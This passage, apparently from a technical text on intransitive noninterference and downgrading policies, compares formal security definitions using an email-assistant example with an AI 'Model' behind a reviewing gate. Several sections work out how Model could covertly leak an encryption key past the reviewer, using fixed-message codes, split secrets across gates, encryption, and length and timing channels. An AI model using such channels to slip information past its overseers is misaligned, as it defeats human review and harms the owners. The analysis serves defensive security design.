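For example, a company's personnel office (H1) might record that it has dismissed an employee, and its complaints office (H2) might record a complaint from the same employee. Each office has its own reviewer, D1 or D2, who decides whether to publish its records. A public register lists the published records in the order in which the offices created them. The reviewers see the records without dates and cannot see the register.

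Let h1 and h2 be the creation of the two records, and d1 and d2 their publication. After "h1 h2 d1 d2" the register lists the dismissal first, and after "h2 h1 d1 d2" it lists the complaint first. A reader can therefore tell whether the complaint came before the dismissal, which could matter in court. The reviewers didn't know the order, because in both histories D1 saw a dismissal and published it, and D2 saw a complaint and published it.

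The register is nevertheless IP-secure. Each office acts before its reviewer, so the intransitive purge for Low keeps all four actions in their original order. The two purged histories differ, so the definition allows Low to observe different things after them.

Van der Meyden objects that D1 and D2 should be able to work out anything Low knows about the two offices by pooling their knowledge, since only they may influence Low directly. Eggert and colleagues find it peculiar that IP-security accepts a system in which Low learns something that D1 and D2 could not learn even together.

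### What the downgraders know together

To make this comparison exact, one needs a definition of what a domain knows. A domain's view is the record of its own actions and everything it observes. Eggert and van der Meyden (2016), in *Dynamic Intransitive Noninterference Revisited*, define it as follows:

- view(ε, u) = obs(s₀, u)
- view(αa, u) = view(α, u) a obs(s₀ · αa, u), if dom(a) = u
- view(αa, u) = view(α, u) ∘ obs(s₀ · αa, u) otherwise

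Here αa is the history α followed by the action a. The symbol ∘ adds the new observation to the record only if it differs from the last one there. Domains have no clock, so a domain that sees no change cannot tell whether anything has happened.

A domain knows a fact if the fact is true in every history that would give the domain the same view. *On Notions of Causality and Distributed Knowledge* (van der Meyden, 2008) starts from the usual definition for groups in the logic of knowledge. A group has pooled knowledge of a fact if the fact is true in every history that would leave each member's view unchanged. In the example, D1's view consists of an empty screen, the dismissal, its own action d1 and whatever the screen shows next. D1's view is the same for both orders of h1 and h2, and so is D2's, so their pooled knowledge does not include the order.

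Van der Meyden then considered a reply to his own objection. Suppose two low domains, L1 and L2, may both influence High, and High observes L1 act before L2. The policy is transitive and the system is plainly secure. But L1 and L2 each observe only their own actions, so their combined observations don't show which acted first. Under the usual definition of pooled knowledge, High therefore knows more than it should.

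He concluded that the definition was at fault because it ignores the order of the group's own actions, which the observer may see for itself. He therefore added this order to what the group knows. With this change, High passes the test, but the objection to IP-security remains. In the two-downgrader example, D1 acts before D2 in both histories, so knowing the order of their own actions does not help the reviewers work out the order of h1 and h2.

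### TA-security

TA-security starts by working out the most that each domain may know. The letters stand for "transmission of information about actions". For a history and an observer u, the function ta gives a tree:

- ta(ε, u) = ε
- ta(αa, u) = (ta(α, u), ta(α, dom(a)), a), if dom(a) → u
- ta(αa, u) = ta(α, u) otherwise

At the start, no domain knows anything. When a domain acts, every domain it may influence adds to its own tree the action and everything the acting domain may know at that moment. The other trees do not change. In each triple, the first entry is what u had before, the second is what the acting domain may know, and the third is the action.

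A machine is TA-secure if obs(s₀ · α, u) = obs(s₀ · α′, u) for every domain u and all histories α and α′ with ta(α, u) = ta(α′, u). That is, a domain must observe the same thing after any two histories that give it the same ta tree.

For the two offices, the trees grow like this:

| History so far | Tree for D1 | Tree for D2 | Tree for Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | (ε, ε, h1) | ε | ε |
| h1 h2 | (ε, ε, h1) | (ε, ε, h2) | ε |
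| h2 | ε | (ε, ε, h2) | ε |
| h2 h1 | (ε, ε, h1) | (ε, ε, h2) | ε |

The rows for "h1 h2" and "h2 h1" are identical, because neither office may influence the other office's reviewer. From then on both histories continue with d1 and d2. When D1 acts, Low's tree becomes

(ε, (ε, ε, h1), d1).

When D2 acts, it becomes

((ε, (ε, ε, h1), d1), (ε, ε, h2), d2).

Eggert (2014), in *Security via Noninterference*, works out both trees in full and gets this result for both. A TA-secure machine must therefore show Low the same thing after "h1 h2 d1 d2" as after "h2 h1 d1 d2". The register shows Low different things, so it is not TA-secure.

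The history "h1 d1 h2 d2" gives Low the same tree again. Low may not learn whether the complaint came before or after the dismissal was published, but it may learn which reviewer published first, since both reviewers influence it directly. If D2 publishes first, the tree has d1 at the top instead of d2.

Low may also learn the order of h1 and h2 if the reviewers' actions reveal it. Suppose D1 publishes the dismissal, D2 then publishes an empty report, and D2 later publishes the complaint. From this history, "h1 d1 d2 h2 d2", Low can work out that the complaint came after the dismissal, and its tree contains that information. A single reviewer who handled both offices could also see which record arrived first and would be free to pass this on.

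### Swapping actions

Eggert and colleagues give another description of TA-security that is easier to apply by hand. Two neighboring actions a and b in a history are swappable for u if the domains that both dom(a) and dom(b) may influence directly include neither u nor any domain that performs a, b or a later action. No domain that could have observed their order directly can then pass it on to u. A machine is TA-secure exactly when it is IP-secure and swapping such actions never changes what u observes.

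In "h1 h2 d1 d2", the actions h1 and h2 are swappable because H1 may influence only itself and D1, and H2 may influence only itself and D2. The actions d1 and d2 are not swappable for Low because D1 and D2 may both influence Low.

An order leak can occur with only one downgrader. Eggert gives an example with the policy High → Downgrader → Low, in which Low observes different things after "h l d" and "l h d", so Low learns whether High acted before or after Low's own action l. The downgrader could not have passed this on, because Low may not influence the downgrader. The intransitive purge keeps all three actions in both histories, so the machine can be IP-secure, but not TA-secure. Such a leak needs at least three domains, because every policy for two domains is transitive.

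The email assistant could leak in the same way. Suppose a job applicant sends another reference, Model drafts a rejection, and Gate sends it. Suppose also that the mail server adds a header, invisible to Gate, that shows the applicant whether Model drafted the rejection before or after she sent the reference. IP-security allows this header, but TA-security does not. If Mailbox delivers the reference before Model starts writing, both definitions allow the applicant to learn this, because Model had the reference and could have mentioned it in the draft.

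In 2008, van der Meyden used a similar three-domain machine to show that his first test of pooled knowledge was incomplete. The test covers only facts about other domains' actions, so it misses a leak about where Low's own action falls among them. He widened the test to include facts about that order.

Even before this change, he could prove that TA-security meets his original demand whenever the policy has no cycles. In that case, anything the observer knows about other domains follows from the order of its direct sources' actions and what each source was permitted to know when it last acted.

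The email policy has a cycle, because outsiders can write to the assistant, so the demand can fail. Suppose an outsider asks whether a merger is going ahead, and Model drafts the one-word answer "Yes". Gate sees only the draft. The outsider knows what she asked, so she learns from the reply that the merger is going ahead, which Gate does not know. TA-security permits this because Model's information reached her through Gate. If an owner wants the reviewer to understand what a reply reveals, the reviewer has to see the incoming email as well.

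TA-security compares only what an observer sees at the end of a history, but Eggert and van der Meyden show that the guarantee also holds against an attacker who keeps a log. If two histories give a domain the same tree, a TA-secure machine also gives it the same view. The tree contains the domain's earlier trees, so the domain must have made the same observations along the way.

### Releasing what the downgrader has not seen

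The tree passes on everything the acting domain is permitted to know, whether or not the domain has observed it. TA-security therefore allows the earlier example in which the mail server attaches hidden text from Model to Gate's next message. Model acted before Gate, so Gate was permitted to know about the text, and the tree for Outside includes it. Van der Meyden gives the example of someone who forwards an email attachment without inspecting it. He considers such behavior undesirable in at least some applications, including downgrading.

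TO-security restricts a domain to passing on what it has actually observed. The letters stand for "transmission of observations". The definition has the same form as TA-security, but the acting domain contributes its view instead of its tree:

- to(ε, u) = obs(s₀, u)
- to(αa, u) = (to(α, u), view(α, dom(a)), a), if dom(a) → u
- to(αa, u) = to(α, u) otherwise

A machine is TO-secure if two histories with the same value of to for u always lead to the same observation for u.

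Because the definition uses the view before action a, it excludes anything the acting domain observes as a result of a. ITO-security includes it, and the "I" stands for "immediate":

- ito(ε, u) = obs(s₀, u)
- ito(αa, u) = (ito(α, u), view(α, u), a), if dom(a) = u
- ito(αa, u) = (ito(α, u), view(αa, dom(a)), a), if dom(a) → u and dom(a) ≠ u
- ito(αa, u) = ito(α, u) otherwise

The second clause makes an exception for the observer's own actions. Eggert explains that without it every machine would count as secure, because the observation under test would already be part of the information u may have.

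Three small machines separate these definitions. All have the policy High → Downgrader → Low, and in all of them Low observes 0 until the downgrader acts after High, then 1. They differ only in what the downgrader itself observes:

| Downgrader observes at the start, after "h" and after "h d" | TO-secure | ITO-secure | TA-secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0, 0, 1 | no | yes | yes |
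| 0, 0, 0 | no | no | yes |

The test compares "h d" with "d" alone. Low observes 1 after "h d" and 0 after "d", so the information permitted to Low must differ between the two histories.

The first machine is the one-bit machine from the discussion of P-security. Its downgrader has already seen High's action when it releases the information. Before the release, the downgrader's view is "0 1" in "h d" and "0" in "d". The values of the function to are (0, 0 1, d) and (0, 0, d), so Low may observe different things.

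In the second machine, the downgrader finds out only by acting. Its view before acting is "0" in both histories, so *to* has the same value in both, (0, 0, d), and the machine fails TO-security. Its view after acting is "0 d 1" in one history and "0 d 0" in the other. The machine passes ITO-security, which takes this difference into account.

The downgrader in the third machine always observes 0, so its view is "0 d 0" after both histories, and the machine fails ITO-security as well. The machine is still TA-secure, because the policy permits the downgrader to have information about h.

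Both TO-security and ITO-security can be stated without a tree. Van der Meyden proved that a machine is TO-secure exactly when each domain's observation depends only on the ordinary purge and on the view that each of its direct sources had built up by that source's last action. TO-security therefore relaxes P-security by also letting a domain's observation depend on what its sources have seen.

*A comparison of semantic models for intransitive noninterference* (van der Meyden, 2007) describes ITO-security similarly for machines in which each action returns an output to the domain that performs it. In these machines, a domain's next output may depend only on the actions and outputs of domains allowed to influence it directly. Van der Meyden introduced ITO-security partly to compare his definitions with one by Roscoe and Goldsmith.

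### The order of strength

Van der Meyden proved that the five definitions form a single scale:

P-security ⇒ TO-security ⇒ ITO-security ⇒ TA-security ⇒ IP-security

Each definition permits more than the one before it. TO-security adds the sources' views to what P-security permits, and ITO-security adds the observation that follows each source's last action. In an ITO-secure machine, a domain's view never contains more than its tree permits, so TA-security also permits the domain to pass on its view. Two histories with the same intransitive purge always have the same tree, so every TA-secure machine is IP-secure.

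None of the implications holds in reverse. The first machine in the table above is TO-secure but not P-secure, the second is ITO-secure but not TO-secure, and the third is TA-secure but not ITO-secure. The public register is IP-secure but not TA-secure.

All five definitions are equivalent for transitive policies, because IP-security is then the same as P-security and the other three lie between them in strength. The choice therefore matters only for intransitive policies, which include every policy that forces information through a gate.

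### Which definition to use

For the email assistant, the definitions differ in what Outside may learn when Gate sends a message:

| Definition | What Gate's message may reveal |
|---|---|
| P-security | only that Gate acted, and which action it took |
| TO-security | also what Gate had observed before it acted |
| ITO-security | also what Gate observes as a result of acting |
| TA-security | also anything Gate was permitted to know, whether or not it saw it |
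| IP-security | also the order of earlier actions, even if nobody on the way could have known it |

Order matters most when two reviewers handle separate cases. Each can judge whether their own record is safe to publish, but they can't judge whether the two records together reveal the order of events, because neither sees the other's case. IP-security allows the system to reveal that order even if nobody decided to release it. TA-security prevents this unless the reviewers' own actions reveal the order.

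Releasing information the gate hasn't seen matters when the owner relies on the gate to inspect what goes out. Suppose a reviewer approves replies from a list of subject lines. Two drafts with the same subject but different bodies look the same to her, but the recipient sees different messages. This system rightly fails TO-security, but it can still be TA-secure.

ITO-security would accept the same system if a copy of each message appeared on the reviewer's screen immediately after she sent it. But a human reviewer needs to see the text before deciding whether to send it, so TO-security suits her better. ITO-security is suitable for a sanitizing program that reads, cleans and sends a draft in a single action, as long as the program observes the draft afterwards.

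Both definitions depend on what the designer counts as an observation. If a reviewer's observation is the page as it appears on her screen, then white text on a white background is unseen and releasing it violates TO-security, but the same release is acceptable if her observation is the underlying file. TO-security also does not rule out a reviewer approving text that is fully displayed without reading it, since her view records what the screen showed.

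TO-security also has drawbacks. It applies to every domain, including those that nobody relies on to inspect anything. A mailbox that hands over sealed attachments would violate it unless the mailbox's observations included their contents. TA-security better suits systems that forward sealed material on purpose. It is also easier to check, because algorithms can decide P-, IP- and TA-security for finite machines, whereas Eggert and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do so for TO- or ITO-security.

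Van der Meyden shows that refining the policy preserves all five guarantees, and all five assume a deterministic machine, so neither point favors one over another. To model random choices, Eggert and van der Meyden suggest treating the source of randomness as an extra domain with its own arrows in the policy. For the assistant, this would be a domain Random with an arrow to Model. In *Intransitive Noninterference in Nondeterministic Systems*, Engelhardt, van der Meyden and Zhang instead propose several ways to extend TA-security to nondeterministic machines.

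IP-security is still enough if the owner cares only about which actions stay secret, not their order. Eggert notes that it also fits systems with a global clock, or at least a global order of events that travels with the information. If every record in the company example carried a reliable time stamp that the reviewers could see, they could work out the order together and would learn nothing new from the register.

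Even so, IP-security saves little work. Van der Meyden showed in 2015 that Rushby's conditions for proving IP-security also establish the stronger TA-security. A designer whose system has a shared clock can keep TA-security by treating the clock as a domain with an arrow to every other domain. If the clock ticks between h1 and h2, D1 may know that the dismissal came before the tick, and D2 may know that the complaint came after it. Low's tree then contains the order, and the register may show it. If no tick separates the two events, their order stays hidden.

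## Limiting what the downgrader lets through

TA-, ITO- and TO-security restrict what Low may learn about the order of events or about information the downgrader never saw, but they don't limit how much the downgrader may release in one action. When a reviewer approves a single email, even TO-security permits the recipient to learn everything the reviewer has seen.

### Four leaks that the intransitive purge accepts

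In *What Is Intransitive Noninterference?* (1999), Roscoe and Goldsmith criticized the intransitive purge because it lets one action by the downgrader reveal everything High did earlier, whatever the action was for. They had tried to use the purge to reason about a downgrader and failed.

Suppose High keeps files, and the downgrader releases them to Low one at a time. Each of these machines has a serious fault:

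- The downgrader releases file A, and the machine sends Low file B as well.
- High writes a secret version of a file and then replaces it with a harmless one. The downgrader releases the file, and the machine sends Low the old version too.
- The downgrader inspects a harmless file, High changes it, and the downgrader then releases the changed file without looking again.
- High puts data into a buffer that bypasses the downgrader. The machine sends the buffer's contents to Low whenever the downgrader does anything, even if it rejects a file.

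IP-security permits all four leaks. In the first case the history is "write A, write B, release A". Both of High's actions come before the downgrader's, so the purge for Low deletes nothing and Low may learn about both files. The same reasoning applies to the other three.

TA-security also permits them. TO-security rules out the third fault, because the downgrader has not seen the changed file. It also rules out the fourth if the buffer is hidden from the downgrader. It permits the first if the reviewer has read both files, even though she chose to release only one.

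### A condition based on determinism

Roscoe and Goldsmith proposed a stricter condition. They described systems in CSP, a notation in which a system is a process that takes part in events. CSP does not distinguish actions from observations, so Low's receipt of a message is an event like any other.

To test a system for Low, we let every domain without an arrow to Low behave arbitrarily and hide its events. The resulting system must be deterministic for Low. If the original system is itself deterministic, this means that whenever two histories become identical after those domains' events are deleted, any Low event that can follow one can also follow the other.

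An ordinary downgrader fails this test. Suppose High writes one of two words and the downgrader's "release" action sends it on:

| History | After deleting High's events | What Low can receive next |
|---|---|---|
| write "attack", release | release | "attack" |
| write "retreat", release | release | "retreat" |

The two histories look the same after the deletion, but Low can receive "attack" only after the first.

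Roscoe and Goldsmith's remedy was to put the released content into the action itself. The downgrader then has one action called release "attack" and another called release "retreat". These remain different after the deletion, so Low may receive different words.

This change exposes all four faults. Low may learn only the text named in the release action, which excludes file B, the old version and the hidden buffer. After inspecting "retreat", the downgrader performs the action release "retreat", and nothing High does to the file afterwards may change what Low receives. Approvals tied to the exact content of a message use the same principle.

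The usual reply is that Roscoe and Goldsmith's stricter condition is in effect the plain purge again. Van der Meyden tested this by translating state machines into CSP, and found that whether it holds depends on the translation. In the first translation, observations are events that a domain may perform at any time, and the condition is exactly P-security.

In the second translation, an output follows every action. Roscoe and Goldsmith had mentioned a variant of their condition for signals, which users can see but cannot block. Van der Meyden wrote out what he took this variant to be and proved that it matches ITO-security. In his view, it may suit a downgrader that audits releases, but it does not let the downgrader control them.

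The reply is therefore right about the main condition, so a downgrader is useful only with the remedy. Van der Meyden calls the remedy a very strong assumption. Like P-security itself, the remedy suits a reviewer who retypes each message better than it suits a sanitizing program. The designer can treat the program's output as a decision made outside the machine, but a proof then shows only that the machine carries out that decision faithfully.

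### Filter functions

Chong and van der Meyden instead write the limit into the policy. An arrow from u to v may be labelled with a filter function f, which takes the history so far, α, and the next action, a. Its value f(α, a) is the most that v may learn from that action. If the value is ε, v may learn nothing, not even that the action took place.

The definition extends TA-security. For each domain u, it builds a list of everything u may know:

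- fta(ε, u) = ε
- fta(αa, u) = fta(α, u), if there is no arrow from dom(a) to u
- fta(αa, u) = fta(α, u) + (fta(α, dom(a)), a), if the arrow has no filter
- fta(αa, u) = fta(α, u) + f(α, a), if the arrow carries the filter f

The plus sign appends one entry to the list, and appending ε changes nothing. A machine complies with the policy if u observes the same thing after any two histories that give u the same list. Without filters, the definition is equivalent to TA-security.

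A filter must also be compatible with the rest of the policy, meaning that its value may depend only on what the sending domain is permitted to know. Otherwise the policy would let a domain pass on information it is not permitted to have.

Filters can allow an ordinary downgrader because they may depend on the history. For the file system, let f(α, release A) be the text of file A when the downgrader last inspected it, and let f be ε for every other action. The downgrader can then use a plain "release A" action, and Low may receive "attack" after one history and "retreat" after another, but all four faults still violate the policy.

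Chong and van der Meyden's example is the Starlight Interactive Link, a device that lets a user on a high-security network also work in windows on a low-security one. The user has one keyboard and one mouse, and a switch determines which network receives the input. The policy has three domains: High, Low and Starlight. Low may send information to High, High and Starlight may send information to each other, and Starlight may send information to Low only through a filter.

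Let t be the action that flips the switch, which starts on High. The filter returns t whenever the user flips the switch. It returns any other Starlight action if the number of earlier flips is odd, which means that Low is selected. Otherwise it returns ε. If the user presses key k1, flips the switch, presses k2, flips it back and presses k3, the filter gives:

| Action | Earlier flips | Filter returns |
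|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0 | ε |
| t | 0 | t |
| k2 | 1 | k2 |
| t | 1 | t |
| k3 | 2 | ε |

Low's list is "t k2 t". The filter is compatible with the policy because it depends only on Starlight's own actions. Chong and van der Meyden prove that, in any machine that complies, Low never knows a fact that depends on High's actions or on keys pressed while High was selected. Without the filter, this would not follow, because the policy would allow Starlight to pass on anything it had received from High.

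A second example is a government agency that releases some of its records but must never reveal anything about its covert employees. Covert and ordinary staff both use a data store, from which a downgrader releases information to the public. The filter returns whatever the downgrader would know if the covert staff had been cut off from everyone else, so the public learns nothing about the covert staff's actions. However, the definition depends on who performed an action, not on what the information is about. If an ordinary employee overhears a covert colleague's name at lunch and types it into a report, the filter lets it through.

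In some systems the operating system or the network can enforce a filter. Usually the trusted component has to enforce it, so engineers must verify that component as well as the arrows.

### Blurring information at a boundary

Another way to limit release is to specify which secrets must remain indistinguishable. Guttman and Rowe (2015), in *A Cut Principle for Information Flow*, model a system as a network of locations that send messages over one-way channels. An observer sees the messages on some channels and tries to infer what happened on others, called the source. The smaller the set of source behaviors consistent with what she saw, the more she has learned.

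A blur operator f sets a limit on this. It takes a set of behaviors and adds every behavior that the observer must not be able to tell apart from them. It has to satisfy three conditions:

- S ⊆ f(S), so blurring never removes a possibility.
- f(f(S)) = f(S), so blurring twice has no further effect.
- Blurring a union of sets gives the union of the blurred sets.

A system limits disclosure to within f if every observation leaves a set S of possible behaviors for which f(S) = S.

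In an election, officials should learn the totals but not who voted for whom. The blur operator takes the set of vote assignments the officials consider possible and adds every way of reassigning the same votes among the voters. Suppose three people vote, two for Ann and one for Ben. The officials may learn this result, but Ben's vote could still have come from any of the three voters. If the officials could rule out one of them, the system would violate the limit, because blurring the remaining set would add that possibility back. A unanimous vote reveals everyone's choice without violating the limit, because reassigning identical votes changes nothing.

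A cut is a set of channels that every path between the source and the observer must cross. Guttman and Rowe's main result, the cut-blur principle, states that if disclosure from the source to a cut is limited to within f, then so is disclosure from the source to the observer.

The proof has three steps:

1. The observer's messages leave several possibilities for what crossed the cut. Each of these leaves a set of possible source behaviors, and the union of these sets is everything the observer must still consider possible.
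2. By assumption, each of these sets is blurred.
3. By the third condition on f, their union is blurred too.

In a simple case, a sanitizer replaces every client's name with "the client", and the blur operator adds every draft that would look the same after the replacement. If an engineer shows that messages leaving the gate don't reveal which of these drafts was the original, then forwarded copies don't reveal it either, provided that no other channel connects their recipients to the assistant.

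The paths in this theorem can follow arrows in either direction, so the cut for the email assistant has to include both the incoming and outgoing mail channels. In Guttman and Rowe's model, a message passes only when both sides take part, so the sender learns something when a mailbox stops accepting mail.

An extension of the principle allows the part of the system beyond the cut to change completely, provided that the change makes no new behavior possible at the cut. Guttman and Rowe apply this to a company network whose routers let only certain kinds of packets out. Outsiders learn nothing about the other packets, however the internet beyond the routers changes. They also extend a guarantee for an election with a single precinct to one with many. A colleague checked both theorems in the proof assistant PVS, using a version of the model in which events have a single order.

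Of the four questions about release, a blur operator covers what may be released and the cut covers where. Filter functions also combine the two, but according to Guttman and Rowe, Chong and van der Meyden appear to have proved a similar result about cuts only for policies without filters. A weakness of blur operators is that they account for which possibilities remain but not how likely each one is. An observation may leave every assignment of votes possible but make some much more likely than others. Guttman and Rowe note that this happens in ThreeBallot, a voting scheme that gives voters receipts.

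### How much can fixed messages carry?

A limit on each message can still let a lot of information out over time. Suppose the email assistant's gate may send only 16 fixed messages, such as "Thank you, we have received your email" and "Please call our office". Nobody can write a secret into any of them, but the choice of message still carries information, at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits each time.

A 128-bit encryption key consists of 32 groups of 4 bits. If Model wants to leak such a key, it can assign one message to each of the 16 possible groups and request the messages in the right order. After 32 messages, the recipient has the whole key:

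32 × 4 = 128 bits

The recipient has to know which message stands for which group, but she can choose the code herself and send it to the assistant in an ordinary email. The 32 replies that reach the gate all look harmless.

A sequence of n messages with M choices each carries at most n log₂ M bits. This calculation ignores timing and assumes the recipient knows when the sequence is complete. Letting Model stop early adds less than a tenth of a bit in total. Other choices add more. If Model can also pick one of eight addresses, all controlled by the same person, each message carries 3 more bits, and 19 messages are enough for the key.

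The bound is a maximum. If a human reviewer picks each message without regard to what Model requests, Model cannot signal through the choice of message. A designer can also limit the number of messages. A limit of five a day lets out at most 20 bits daily, so leaking the key takes a week.

Counting bits works well for keys, which are useless to an attacker until she has most of the bits. It works less well for other secrets, such as whether a merger is going ahead. That is a single bit, and any gate allowed to send two different messages can reveal it.

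### Encryption as a downgrader

In the encryption controller, Crypto is a downgrader between Red, the side with the secrets, and Black, the side facing the network. The encrypted text depends on the secret message, so what Black observes varies with the message Red sends. The device therefore fails P-security. It satisfies IP-security, but it would still do so if Crypto sent everything unencrypted.

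Filter functions do not solve the problem either. A filter that returns only the length of the message forbids Black from seeing the ciphertext, because two messages of the same length have different ciphertexts. If the filter returns the ciphertext instead, the definition permits the device but does not distinguish a strong cipher from one anybody can break.

These definitions assume an observer who draws every conclusion that follows from what she sees, however long it takes. Backes and Pfitzmann (2005), in *Computational Probabilistic Non-Interference*, point out that an observer with unlimited computing power can break any public-key encryption scheme by computing every possible encryption of every possible message and comparing the results with the ciphertext. Even an observer with limited power may guess the right message by luck. A definition that suits real encryption therefore has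 to limit the observer's computing power and allow a tiny chance of success.

Their test, first published in 2002, is a guessing game. Applied to the controller, it works like this:

1. Red receives a random bit b, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability.
2. Red tries to communicate b to Black through the system.
3. Black outputs a guess, b*.

The system prevents information flow from Red to Black if, for all efficient strategies,

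P(b* = b) ≤ ½ + s(k),

where k is a security parameter, such as the length of the key, and s is a negligible function. Negligible means that s(k) eventually becomes smaller than 1/Q(k) for every positive polynomial Q. For example, 2⁻ᵏ is negligible but 1/k² is not. A strategy is efficient if its running time is at most polynomial in k.

Black can always guess correctly with probability ½ by flipping a coin. If the cipher is good and nothing else about the traffic varies, Black can do only negligibly better, even though every ciphertext depends on a secret. The encryption also has to be randomized, because otherwise Red could signal a 1 by sending the same message twice, and Black would see the same ciphertext twice.

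*Cryptographically sound implementations for typed information flow security* (2008) applies a similar idea to programs. It translates programs that rely on access control for shared memory into programs that protect unguarded memory with encryption and signatures. Its typing rules treat the correct use of encryption as a controlled form of release, and they hold against both passive and active adversaries.

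### What a third party should be able to recognize

The guessing game does not allow for deliberate release. If a trusted third party may forward Red's messages unencrypted, Black can easily learn b. In 2003, Backes and Pfitzmann proposed several versions for intransitive policies in *Intransitive Non-Interference for Cryptographic Purposes*.

Backes and Pfitzmann's first version requires that the third party be able to stop the flow. In their example, a company's secretary handles letters to the chief executive from most customers, and a few customers may write to the executive directly. The system satisfies this version if the secretary, with help from those few, can keep everyone else from reaching the executive. They found this version too coarse, since a secretary should also be able to read a letter and judge whether to pass it on.

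The second version therefore requires that the third party be able to recognize the flow. If the recipient can guess b noticeably better than by chance, then an efficient program given only what the third party saw must be able to as well. This resembles van der Meyden's requirement that downgraders be able to work out together whatever Low learns about High, but it takes computing power into account.

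When there are several third parties, the program needs everything seen by a group that together covers every path from sender to recipient. One member's view may not be enough, because the sender can split a secret between them. Suppose there are two gates, each passing only the same 16 fixed messages, numbered 0 to 15, and Model is sending the number 11 (1011 in binary). It picks a random number, say 6 (0110), and sends message 6 through the first gate. It then compares 1011 and 0110 digit by digit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree, and sends the result, 13 (1101), through the second gate. The number sent through each gate is random on its own, but the recipient can combine 6 and 13 in the same way to get 11.

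Public-key encryption causes a different problem. The executive can publish an encryption key, and a customer can use it to encrypt a letter that the secretary forwards but cannot read. The system then fails the second version. Backes and Pfitzmann solve this by assuming that the executive wants the secretary's protection and shares her secrets with him. Formally, the program that stands in for the secretary also receives the random choices the executive used to generate her key.

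This solution does not suit the email assistant, where the recipient may be the attacker. An outsider can email a public key to the assistant, and Model can use it to encrypt the mailbox's contents. The outsider will not share her private key with the gate. A gate that forwards text it cannot read therefore does not meet the second version.

Backes and Pfitzmann's definition for downgrading is close to Roscoe and Goldsmith's remedy. A trusted user labels each message she gives the system as High or Low. If Low can guess a secret bit, an efficient program must be able to guess it from only the messages labeled Low. A system may therefore send Low the text of file A and an encrypted copy of file B, as long as the user released A and the encryption hides B.

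### Headers, length and timing

Encryption hides the body of a message, but an observer on the network still sees where the message is going, how long it is and when it was sent. These details can reveal a lot even if Red is honest. A one-word answer looks different from a long refusal, and a burst of messages to a law firm suggests a legal problem.

If Red is hostile, it can use the same features as a code. Suppose Red can choose among 16 addresses and 16 distinguishable sending times. Suppose also that the cipher rounds messages up to a multiple of 16 bytes, with a maximum of 1,024 bytes, which gives 64 possible lengths:

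| Visible feature | Choices | Bits per message |
|---|---|---|
| Address in the header | 16 | 4 |
| Length | 64 | 6 |
| Sending time | 16 | 4 |
| All three together | 16,384 | 14 |

If Red can choose the three independently, it can leak a 128-bit key in ten messages without Black having to break the cipher. In the guessing game, Red sends a long message for 1 and a short one for 0, so Black always guesses correctly.

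The designer can remove the length code by padding every message to 1,024 bytes, which wastes capacity when most messages are short. Sending one message at every clock tick, with a dummy message when Red has nothing to send, removes the timing code but adds delay and traffic. The address has to stay readable, but a censor in Bypass can reduce the number of permitted addresses. If only one is permitted, Red cannot choose the destination.

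Even the formal definition needs an assumption about timing. Backes and Pfitzmann add a fair scheduler to their model to decide when messages arrive. They explain that an adversary who controlled the schedule could always make information flow.

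## Marking release points in program code

A gate is a program, and most of its instructions do not need to release information. A sanitizer might read a draft, look up client names, write a log entry and copy the cleaned text into an outgoing message. Only the copying step should release secret information, but a policy's arrows connect whole components, so they cannot limit release to that step.

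*Controlled Declassification based on Intransitive Noninterference* (Mantel and Sands, 2004) applies the idea to individual instructions. Mantel and Sands see the key problem as permitting exceptions to a policy without permitting too much. In their approach, each exception connects two particular security levels and takes effect only at instructions the programmer has marked.

### Levels, exceptions and marked assignments

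Every variable in the program has a security level, and the policy consists of two relations between levels. The first is an ordinary ordering, written ≤, which lets information move upward freely. The second, written ⇝, lists the permitted downgrades and need not be transitive. For example, a policy with the levels Public ≤ Secret ≤ Top Secret might allow the downgrades Top Secret ⇝ Secret and Secret ⇝ Public, but not Top Secret ⇝ Public.

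The programmer marks a release by putting an assignment in brackets. If l is a low variable and h is a high one, l := h is a forbidden leak, but [l := h] is a permitted release, provided the policy contains the matching exception. Under the three-level policy, a program cannot copy a top-secret variable t directly to a public variable p, even with brackets. It has to release the value twice, first with [s := t], where s is secret, and then with [p := s]. These instructions act as the downgraders DownS and DownP in the earlier drawing.

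### Comparing two runs step by step

The security condition compares two runs of the program from the standpoint of one observer. The runs start with memories that agree on every variable the observer may read but may differ elsewhere. They then proceed in lockstep, and each pair of steps has to obey two rules:

- An ordinary step reveals nothing. If the memories looked the same to the observer before the step, they must look the same afterwards.
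- A marked step may reveal only what its source level holds, and only to observers cleared for its target level. If the memories agreed on everything visible at the source level, the step may not create a difference.

After every step, the rest of the program must pass the same test from all pairs of memories that look alike to the observer, not just from the pair that the two runs have reached. Sabelfeld and Sands call this a "policy reset".

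Because of the reset, a marked release does not justify a later unmarked one. Suppose a and b are low variables. The program "[a := h]; b := a" is secure because its second step copies a value that is already low. The program "[a := h]; b := h" is insecure, even though b ends up with the same value as a. The second comparison includes memories that agree on a and differ on h, so the unmarked step can give b different values. The intransitive purge is more lenient, since it lets Low learn everything High did before the downgrader's last action.

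Starting afresh also makes the condition reject some programs that look harmless. Dam's *Decidability and Proof Systems for Language-Based Noninterference Relations* gives the example of a program that sets l to 0 and then copies h to l if l equals 1. Run alone, the program never copies h, but the condition rejects it because the fresh comparison includes memories in which l is 1. Dam considers the rejection reasonable for concurrent programs, where another thread could change l between the two steps.

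The lockstep comparison also assumes an observer who can count steps. A loop that reduces h to zero one unit at a time therefore counts as insecure, because it runs longer for larger values of h. Sabelfeld and Sands point out that overestimating the attacker is safe but can rule out useful programs that are intuitively secure.

### When the choice of branch leaks

The two rules matter most when a secret decides which release takes place:

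if h = 0 then [l := h1] else [l := h2]

In the email example, h could be 0 unless a merger is going ahead, h1 could be "Thank you for your email", and h2 could be "Please call our office". Both assignments are marked, but as with the 16 fixed messages, the choice of reply reveals whether a merger is going ahead.

The condition of Mantel and Sands detects this leak as follows:

1. Take two memories that differ only in h, which is 0 in one and 1 in the other. Testing h is an ordinary step that changes no variable, so it passes.
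2. The first run now has [l := h1] left to execute, and the second has [l := h2]. The comparison starts afresh, so it includes the case in which both memories are identical.
3. From identical memories, one run sets l to "Thank you for your email" and the other sets it to "Please call our office". No difference at the source level accounts for this, so the program fails.

To repair the program, the programmer has to release the result of the test as well:

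[l0 := (h = 0)]; if l0 then [l := h1] else [l := h2]

Here l0 is a low variable, so the program always takes the same branch from two memories that look alike to Low. Outsiders still learn at least as much from l as before, but anyone who audits the brackets now sees that the program releases a fact about h.

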